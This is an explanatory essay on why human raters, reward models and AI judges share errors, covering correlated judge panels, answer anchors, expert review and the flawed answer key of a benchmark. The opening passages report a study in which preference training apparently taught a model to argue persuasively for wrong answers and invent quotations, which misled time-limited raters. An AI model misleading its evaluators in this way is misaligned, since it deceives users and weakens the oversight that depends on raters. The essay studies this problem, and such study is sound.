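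Lower effort does not explain why people accepted more errors. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and sometimes included invented quotations or statistics. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to write. One of its wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. A wrong program from the untrained model passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first one.

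Other researchers later examined the code and found faults that undermine the claim about training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before the model read them, which usually removed the information needed to answer. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story. With little basis for choosing the right answer, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it well.

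When these researchers gave both the model and the general reward model the full stories, accuracy rose along with reward, whereas it had fallen slightly under the original conditions. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but removed the stories, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as reward rose, so the missing stories do not fully explain the original decline.

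The original team replied that training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to read it. That fairly describes some rating work, but the paper had presented its setup as standard training and mentioned neither restriction. The re-examination was also limited, because it corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code had cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions, but nobody has shown how much that affected the result.

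Under a three-minute limit, people in the study accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that argued well, even though they could have found the right answer in the story. The study is no longer good evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people, but its measurements of people are more reliable because they don't depend on how the model became persuasive.

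Those people probably did not share a false belief with the model, since a reader has no reason to start with one about an unfamiliar story. The reward model was more like a rater judging the Monopoly mascot from memory, because it had nothing to check an answer against and could reward only answers that sounded right.

### When the reward model is worse than its raters

Reward models can also favour poor answers that most people would reject. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three model judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

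Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with people more than half the time. They conflicted least on lists, about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. The model judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

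The reward models' training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn such a slight preference into a consistent one, especially if jargon accompanies better answers in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5% by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost.

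These results are about style, not truth. But they are a reason not to blame raters for everything a reward model scores highly, as are the results for the image scorers that scored a typical animal above the correct number of branches.

### Errors that nobody reports

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked at how errors pass between chatbots and the people who evaluate them. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, and two analysts judged the same answers before reading the evaluators' comments. All of them belonged to the research team. The first two rounds used detailed questions about quality, and the third asked only for reports of errors.

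The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, and they often missed contradictions or poor sources. One user wanted to see cherry blossom in Japan but could travel only in mid-May. The chatbot suggested three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then. Evaluators rarely reported irrelevant suggestions like these.

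The third round included questions about things that do not exist, such as changes to a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, described the charter as adopted in May 2025. Gemini correctly stated that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected. Gemini also described the results of an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels.

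Like the seahorse emoji, the charter seems likely to exist, because UNESCO works on education and AI. An evaluator and a model could both infer its existence from that. But the prompt also took the charter for granted, so the evaluators may have overlooked the problem without having any belief about the charter, as people do when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Three colleagues reading a small set of answers can show that such errors go unnoticed, but not how often this happens in ordinary rating.

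### Ratings with no stable opinion behind them

A rater can also approve an answer without having a settled view of it. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores people gave when they rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot conversations, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the similar pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure was 36%. Ghafouri and colleagues also showed that removing inconsistent raters can change majority verdicts.

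One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm score to one request for help making a nuclear reactor dangerous, and the lowest to a request that differed only in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that the person probably had no real preference in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14.

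Tests of consistency don't catch a firmly held false belief, because someone who firmly remembers the Monopoly man's monocle will give the same wrong verdict every time. Removing inconsistent raters could even make the error look more popular. Suppose that four raters in ten remember a monocle, two know there is none and four guess, splitting evenly. The monocle answer wins six votes out of ten, or 60%. If a developer removes the guessers, it wins four out of six, or 67%.

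Raters should invent fewer preferences on questions of fact than on questions about harm, but those who know nothing about the fact still have to choose.

### Do model judges prefer the familiar answer?

Model judges have a weakness that looks more like a schema. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) call it familiar knowledge bias in *OffsetBias*. When an instruction involves an idiom or a well-known fact, the judge prefers an answer that repeats the familiar version to one that follows the instruction. For example, if someone asked for a new ending to a proverb, the judge might prefer an answer that gave the usual one.

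Park and colleagues found the bias by examining cases in which judges such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 had chosen the wrong answer. They guessed the cause and tested the guess on further examples. They kept six kinds of bias that lowered most of the judges' scores and built 80 test cases from them. With so few for each kind, the test cases are better for showing that a judge has a weakness than for measuring how large the weakness is.

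The familiar answer in these tests is often true in general and wrong only as a response to the instruction. Choosing it is therefore more like reading a misspelled logo as the correct word than like believing that the Monopoly man wears a monocle. Park and colleagues also trained a judge on 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer was more appealing. The judge became more resistant to the six biases, so the weakness can be at least partly corrected.

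Other researchers have found that model judges score predictable text more highly than people do. This may come from the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated, since a judge trained on human preferences might learn to favor familiar wording as the raters do. Nik Khah and Bahreini (September 2026) tested this idea in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two families of small open models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training.

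Each version wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. A separate model measured how predictable each story was:

surprise = −(average log-probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

A low value means a predictable story. The researchers then fitted each judge's choices to the formula

P(judge picks story x over story y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

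A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is equal. For OLMo 2, b was −0.057 before any of this training and −0.069 at the end. The two stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so the original preference amounted to about 2.3 percentage points (0.057 × 0.40) and the change to less than one. Zephyr's judge moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076. These estimates are quite uncertain because they rest on ten writing prompts, but the data make a shift towards predictable stories of more than about five points unlikely, even for the pairs that differed most in surprise.

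Training did change how the models wrote. The stories became 7–9% less surprising for OLMo 2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr, as measured by a model from the other family. Nearly all of this change came from fine-tuning on example answers. Stories from the versions trained on preferences were, if anything, slightly more surprising by this measure than stories from the stage before.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also found clearer problems than a preference for the predictable. The order of the stories affected trained judges more when they were asked which was "more creative". Asked the same question, one version of Zephyr chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time. It did much better when asked which was "better", so the wording of the question can matter more than the judge's training.

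The result offers only limited reassurance. Both families are small, and a story about a last phone call cannot be factually wrong. A judge could be indifferent to predictable prose and still accept a predictable falsehood. The finding also doesn't rule out typicality bias in reward models.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured raters on questions where they already held the same false belief as the model. Without that measurement, a false acceptance rate can have very different causes. Let q be the share of raters who believe the false answer before they see it, a₁ the rate at which they accept it, and a₀ the rate at which everyone else does. Then

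false acceptance rate = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀

If 65% of raters accept a wrong answer, it could mean that none of them believed it beforehand and 65% failed to catch the error. It could also mean that half of them already believed it and always accepted it, while the other half accepted it 30% of the time. If more time reduced the acceptance rate among raters without the belief to 10%, the overall rate would fall to 10% in the first case but only to 55% in the second.

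Researchers' checks for mistakes in their datasets also tend to remove the examples needed to study shared errors. GPT-4 wrote about half of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used and helped a researcher verify them, so a falsehood that GPT-4 believed was unlikely to be included. Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to confirm that the bad answers in their training pairs were wrong. If GPT-4 had shared one of those errors, it would have judged the answer correct and removed the pair.

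To test this directly, researchers could ask people a set of factual questions and ask a model the same questions without hinting at a view. After checking both sets of answers against a reliable source, they could have the same people rate the model's answers, and compare how often its errors won approval from people who had made the same mistake and from people who had not. They would need to wait between the questions and the ratings, because people who have just given an answer may defend it to stay consistent.

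The visual Mandela effect studies measured how many people choose the monocle, but nobody then asked those people to rate a model's answer about it. Wen and colleagues' figure of 65% is a poor substitute because it comes from hard questions, persuasive arguments and a strict time limit. It is probably too high for everyday questions, but it could be too low for the monocle, since a rater who remembers one has no reason to doubt an answer that mentions it.

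## Why does agreement among evaluators not reveal a shared error?

Adding raters makes the majority answer more consistent, but it does not correct a false belief that most raters hold. Suppose 60% of a pool wrongly remember the Monopoly mascot with a monocle. A majority of nine raters from that pool will pick the monocle answer 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 will pick it 98% of the time.

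### How much is another rater worth?

The value of an extra rater depends on ρ, the correlation between raters' errors across many questions. It is 0 if one rater's mistakes tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same ones. If k raters each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

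Adding raters shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. A smaller number of fully independent raters would have the same variance, and that number is the effective panel size:

effective panel size = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Together they remove bias about as well as 12/(1 + 11 × 0.9), or 1.1, independent evaluators would. Even a panel of thousands could not exceed the equivalent of 1/0.9, or 1.11. The random noise in the twelve evaluators' average falls to 29% of one evaluator's, so the panel's scores are much steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased. Averaging also leaves unchanged any bias that every evaluator holds to the same degree.

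Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never talk to each other. Suppose one question in ten is misleading, like the monocle question, and 80% of raters get it wrong, while only 5% get each of the others wrong. A single rater is wrong on 12.5% of questions. The correlation between two raters' errors is 0.46, so nine raters are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. A majority vote of the nine is almost never wrong on the ordinary questions, but it is wrong on 98% of the misleading ones. Voting therefore lowers the error rate only from 12.5% to 9.8%, and nearly all the remaining errors are on misleading questions, which most raters get wrong.

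### Panels of model judges

Model judges are cheap enough to use in panels, and developers often pick them from different companies, hoping their mistakes will differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority of nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time.

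All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks, which suggests that people's mistakes are more varied than models'. But in these datasets, the correct answer is whatever most of 100 people chose. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, the misreading counts as correct, so the estimate leaves out the errors that most people share.

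More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten judges built from five small open models were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.21, and they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

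Mixing strong and weak judges doesn't necessarily solve this. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective panel size, which measures the judges' independence, doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A weak judge can add an independent vote that is often wrong.

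Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models would give the same true answer and be marked wrong. The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for judging others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, because the mistakes they shared with it were marked correct.

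Agreement is better evidence of correctness when there are many ways to be wrong. Two models that get a competition mathematics problem wrong will often reach different numbers, so a match suggests that both are right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was the best way to choose from 12 candidate solutions without knowing the answer, although shared errors still limited its accuracy. But a yes-or-no question such as "Does the mascot wear a monocle?" has only one wrong answer, so evaluators who get it wrong will all agree with each other.

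Evaluators can agree on the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if one wrong option is especially attractive. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was not possible to tell from the votes which model was right.

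### Why no formula can find the error in the scores

A cleverer calculation might seem able to separate shared errors from real quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that evaluators' scores alone are not enough. In simplified form, each score has two parts:

score = true quality + error

Now choose any amount h for each answer. Add it to the answer's true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

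(true quality + h) + (error − h) = true quality + error

Every score stays the same, although the true quality of the answers has changed. The only condition is that h averages zero across the possible answers to a prompt, because the proof defines errors so that they average zero too. The full version also gives each evaluator a fixed offset for each prompt, which does not affect the argument.

Suppose three raters score two answers about the mascot. The table shows two explanations of their scores, where h is −3 for the monocle answer and +3 for the other.

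| Answer | Scores | If the raters are nearly right | If the raters share a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a monocle | 8, 7, 9 | Quality 8; errors 0, −1, +1 | Quality 5; errors +3, +2, +4 |
| Without a monocle | 5, 6, 4 | Quality 5; errors 0, +1, −1 | Quality 8; errors −3, −2, −4 |

The scores are identical in both cases, so anything a developer calculates from them, including the average, the spread and the size of the majority, is identical too.

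Disagreement between raters can't settle the matter either. Split each error into a part c that all k evaluators share, which is the common-mode error, and an independent part u of each evaluator's own. Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = (k − 1)/k × Var(u)

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the evaluators' scores and their mean. The shared part c does not appear in the second formula. A developer who sent only disputed answers to an expert would catch many errors that averaging would have removed anyway, but would miss a monocle answer that every rater liked.

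Shared error also matters more when a developer selects answers by their scores. If the errors have no extreme tails, and ignoring any fixed offset, the highest score among K answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. Here v measures the spread of the panel's average error, including the error that the evaluators share. Generating 16 answers instead of 4 raises this limit by about 41%.

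The proof shows that we need either outside evidence or a further assumption to tell the two columns of the table apart. It does not show that shared errors are common or that raters' scores are useless.

#### Asking raters what others will say

One such assumption is that the people who know the truth also know that most others are wrong. The "surprisingly popular" method uses this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. It then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

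This method could work for the monocle. Suppose 60 raters out of 100 remember one, and on average they expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40 know about the common mistake and expect 70% to make it. The average prediction is 82%, but only 60% choose the monocle. Because the monocle is less popular than predicted, the method chooses "no monocle".

The method is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof because it collects extra information and assumes something about who knows what. It would fail if the 40 raters had never heard of the mistake and expected everyone to answer correctly. The average prediction would then be only 54%, and the monocle would be the surprisingly popular answer.

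Models rarely meet the assumption. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the surprisingly popular method and four other ways of combining answers on five open models, with 25 answers from each model. No method consistently beat a single answer. On a small set of expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular method's answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the truth.

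Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with agreement scores of up to 0.35 on a scale where chance is 0. Some of the correlation between models must therefore come from shared tendencies in choosing answers, and correcting false claims in their training data would not remove all of it.

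### When two checkers accept the same falsehood

Developers often have one model check another and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as the case in which both accept the same false claim. If the two checkers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

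false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If every claim that fools the better checker also fools the other, they both accept 5%. Each checker's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second case has ten times as many undetected errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, so the weaker checker exposes only half of the better one's mistakes.

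Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. They judged each claim using the model's yes-or-no answer and, separately, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect truth from the model's internal activity. When they set both methods to accept the same share of claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims using answers and 9.1% using one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

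Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With the same type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates, so a modest fall in correlation has a small effect.

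False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would do better to measure particular pairs than to assume that different companies' models make different mistakes. The models in this study gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, so these percentages may not apply to the strongest judges now in use.

### A test that needs no answer key

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues give each checker a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a checker that accepts both has made a mistake. If two checkers each accept both claims, they share an error. The proportion of claim pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

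Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the test proves they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4, at least one checker rejects the true claim, and the test misses the shared error.

After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the data. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what pairs of models both accepted was false, and the test could prove that at least 2–11% was false.

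The test cannot detect a false belief that is held consistently. Someone who falsely remembers the mascot with a monocle accepts "The mascot wears a monocle" and rejects "The mascot does not wear a monocle". If the mascot did wear one, a person who knew the truth would give the same verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no calculation from the verdicts can distinguish the two cases, for much the same reason that scores can't reveal a shared error.

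The test is better at finding checkers that accept whatever they read. It might catch a model judge that rejects the claim that a seahorse emoji exists but still approves an answer that assumes one. But the test becomes less useful as checkers become more consistent, because a checker that never contradicts itself will pass no matter how many false beliefs it has.

The probes' confidence can also help identify shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how unsure the less certain probe was. In the most uncertain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. This ranking could help a developer decide which claims to review first, although someone must already have trained the probes on claims with known answers. It is less likely to expose a firmly held false belief, and people are often confident that the Monopoly man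 wears a monocle.

### Measuring against an anchor

To measure shared error reliably, developers need a standard of correctness that does not come from the evaluators they are testing. The simplest is a set of questions with known answers, mixed into the raters' ordinary work. The set needs many questions whose most common answer is wrong. Randomly chosen questions mostly measure general accuracy, because the most common answer to most questions is right.

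*Judging by the Cover* (2026) builds true and false statements from misconceptions, superstitions and Mandela effects, and requires each false statement to express something people actually believe. Its instructions warn against accidentally writing a true statement in place of a false one, such as "Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand." They also ask for some false statements that contain a negation, because a judge could otherwise do well by trusting every negated sentence.

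The set also needs familiar claims that are true. Without them, a rater who rejected everything familiar would get a perfect score. Suppose raters accept 10% of unfamiliar falsehoods, 70% of familiar falsehoods, and 95% of familiar truths. The gap between the first two figures shows how much they rely on what sounds typical.

Such a set can include only errors that someone has already discovered. A developer would therefore also need to check a random sample of the model's real answers against reliable sources, including answers that every rater approved. That is expensive, but the sample can be fairly small if the aim is only to estimate how common shared errors are. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose the best voting method for each of eight factuality datasets, and ordinary majority vote was chosen every time. Knowing that judges share errors therefore did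 not lead to a better way of counting their votes.

#### Why one anchor may not be enough

Anchors can also be wrong. If the author of an answer key shares the raters' false memory of the monocle, the key will agree with the raters and the results won't show the error. Random mistakes in an anchor can make a shared error appear where there is none, because when the key is wrong and the raters are right, they all appear to make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that if the anchor's random errors have variance τ², the measured variance of the panel's average error rises by τ², while disagreement between evaluators stays the same.

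A second anchor can correct for errors in the first. For each answer, the developer measures how far the evaluators' scores are from each anchor, then calculates how the two sets of differences vary together. The anchors' errors cancel out on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors. This independence is more plausible when the anchors are of different kinds, such as a program that checks exact answers and a separate model judge, than when they are two similar models.

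The correction is hard to use in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two model judges from different families as anchors. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the measured errors depended heavily on which judge was the anchor. They also tried to set a guaranteed limit on the panel's error in mathematics, using an exact-answer check and a model judge. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and a precise limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

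Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks what happens when an anchor has some of the same bias as the evaluators. In simplified form,

evaluator's score = quality + c + own error

anchor's score = quality + λc + own error

where c is the shared bias and λ is how much of it the anchor has. An anchor with λ = 0 is free of the bias, and one with λ = 1 has as much as the evaluators. With at least two evaluators and two anchors, Sunkavalli can estimate how far each anchor is affected from the way the scores vary together. The estimate becomes unreliable as λ approaches 1, because the anchor then provides no independent view of the bias.

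The method also assumes only one shared bias. If a second bias affects evaluators and anchors equally, the calculation counts it as quality, with no sign of the error. Sunkavalli tried the method on a panel of human raters and a panel of models from six providers, and both failed a preliminary check of the assumptions. A developer can't yet rely on statistics to repair a poor anchor, so obtaining the answers in a different way matters more. For the monocle, a photograph of the game's box is a better anchor than several people's memories of it.

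### Auditing people and models on the same cases

People and models do not always make the same mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four models could spot AI-generated images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to judge the same images correctly, with a correlation of 0.66–0.84 between any two of them. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26–0.34, so a person could catch many of a model's mistakes on such images. A person may not catch as many mistakes about popular culture, where models learn from text written by people with the same false memories. Developers need to measure how much people's and models' mistakes overlap on the kind of task they care about.

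Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit of this kind for hospitals that want a model to check doctors' diagnoses. The model receives the same information as the doctor, who records a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The auditors compare both with a reference diagnosis and sort each case into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

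In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0%, only the model is wrong in 6.0%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. The doctor is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times as high.

The model could still be a useful check, because it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the doctor gets wrong. A ratio above 1 means that the second opinion is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the ratio is above, for example, 1.2. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass such an audit only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000. A small audit can therefore reveal a large overlap but can't establish that there is none.

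The doctor and the model must answer separately, because either can influence the other. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a model gave its diagnoses before or after the doctor. When the model answered second, its diagnoses included all of the doctor's in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. According to Amoei and colleagues, nobody has yet published the full four-way comparison for doctors and a model on a hospital's own cases.

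The same design would work for a rater and a model answering factual questions. Suppose an auditor asks both of them 1,000 ordinary questions and 200 whose typical answer is false. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| | Ordinary questions | Questions with a false typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,000 | 200 |
| Rater wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 50 | 60 |
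| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 5 | 30 |
| Both give the same false answer | 8 | 50 |
| Share of the model's errors that the rater also makes | 16% | 83% |

The rater would catch most of the model's ordinary errors but few of its errors on questions whose typical answer is false. Even if such questions were rare, they could account for many of the errors that raters approve. Suppose they make up 2% of the questions users ask. In 10,000 questions, the model would make 490 ordinary errors, of which the rater would share about 78, and 60 errors on questions with a false typical answer, of which the rater would share about 50. The 2% of questions would then produce 39% of the shared errors.

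The auditor could test any proposed remedy on the same questions. The 58 where the rater and the model gave the same false answer matter most, so the remedy's errors must differ from both of theirs. A different kind of checker may do better here than another model of the same kind. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), pairs of large language models that labelled political texts shared 52% and 63% of their combined errors on two tasks. These models shared only 24% and 27% with RoBERTa, an older type of language model. RoBERTa therefore made different mistakes, but not necessarily fewer.

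High accuracy alone does not meet the standard. A checker that caught only five of the 58 errors shared by the rater and the model, but got every other question right, would still be about 96% accurate in this audit.

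## Do expert panels catch what ordinary raters miss?

A developer worried about false beliefs that most raters share can hire subject experts, who know the exceptions to general patterns. Many people know that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania and conclude that it is the state capital. Someone who also knows that the capital is Harrisburg won't make that mistake. Experts also tend to know where to look up an answer. A pharmacist who is unsure how long an opened medicine keeps can consult the standard, while a lay rater may not know that one exists.

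These advantages are limited to each expert's own field. A dermatologist is no more likely than anyone else to remember what the Monopoly mascot wears, so a panel of doctors would probably approve an answer that wrongly gives him a monocle about as often as other raters would. The developer needs a board game collector for that question, and perhaps a different expert for the next sentence of the same answer.

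### Professionals and laypeople on the same questions

Expertise does not always remove the expectations that mislead everyone else. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students with no training in art estimated the prices of the same 90 artworks. The professionals were better at telling expensive works from cheap ones. The judgements of 14 professionals followed the real prices to a statistically significant degree, compared with those of 5 students.

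Both groups still put too few works above $30,000. Expensive art is rare, so people who did not recognise a work sensibly guessed low. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so combining their votes counted that expectation 20 times. A developer would have identified more of the expensive works by asking one professional at random than by taking the panel's vote.

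Pricing a painting differs from rating a chatbot's answer, and 20 people per group is a small sample. But the professionals, like people who make the monocle error, filled a gap with what is usual.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts' mistakes differ from models'. Amoei and colleagues, who proposed the audit of doctors' and models' shared errors, cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model. But lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose on a mammogram are also hard for AI, and a model trained on medical writing may have picked up doctors' habits of thought along with their knowledge.

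### How experts write evaluations

Developers can also have experts write the questions and the marking scheme, then let other people or programs do the scoring. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, works this way. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion describes one thing an answer should or should not do and carries a positive or negative number of points. A reviewer or a model judge then records whether the answer meets it.

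Specific scoring criteria reduce how much the judge has to know. If a criterion awards five points for stating that the mascot has no monocle, a judge who remembers a monocle can still score the answer correctly by looking for that statement. But criteria only protect against mistakes that their author thought of. A false detail elsewhere in the answer would not lower the score unless another criterion covered it.

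Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, relies on experts for the correct answers. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised it and describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Contributors had to supply an answer, a detailed explanation and their own name and affiliation.

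Several leading models then tried each question, and only the questions that the models failed, about 13,000, went forward. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organisers and reviewers chose the final set in a second round, and after its release they invited the public to report problems.

This is more checking than most preference data gets. But the first reviewers did not have to verify an author's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes, so a specialist's mistake could pass if it looked reasonable to another specialist.

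### Errors in the answer key

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI tools to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research directly contradicted the official answer or its explanation for 29% of the questions, give or take 3.7 percentage points.

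One question asked what adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The official answer was nectar. The auditors found reports of related insects feeding on nectar, but none of snakeflies doing so. The answer was meant as an exception to a general rule, which is the kind of knowledge experts are hired for, but it was apparently wrong.

Another question was how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, but the auditors and an independent expert thought the American pharmacy standard applies that limit to vials and that an ampoule should be used immediately. They suspected that the mistake came from a slide in a presentation on a pharmacy regulator's website, and they noticed that AI research tools often gave the same answer, based on that slide. If they are right, an expert and a model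 shared an error because both relied on one misleading slide.

FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and every question the models solve is removed. The models solve 85% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves about 143. Models are marked correct on a faulty question only if they give the same wrong answer as its author. If that happens 5 times, 45 faulty questions remain. This filtering alone raises the share of questions with a wrong answer from 5% to 24%.

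The same filter removes errors that an author shares with the models. If the models had shared a chemist's false belief, they would have given the chemist's answer, and the organisers would have rejected the question as too easy. The audit is therefore good evidence that experts make mistakes, but we can learn little from it about how often they make the same mistakes as models.

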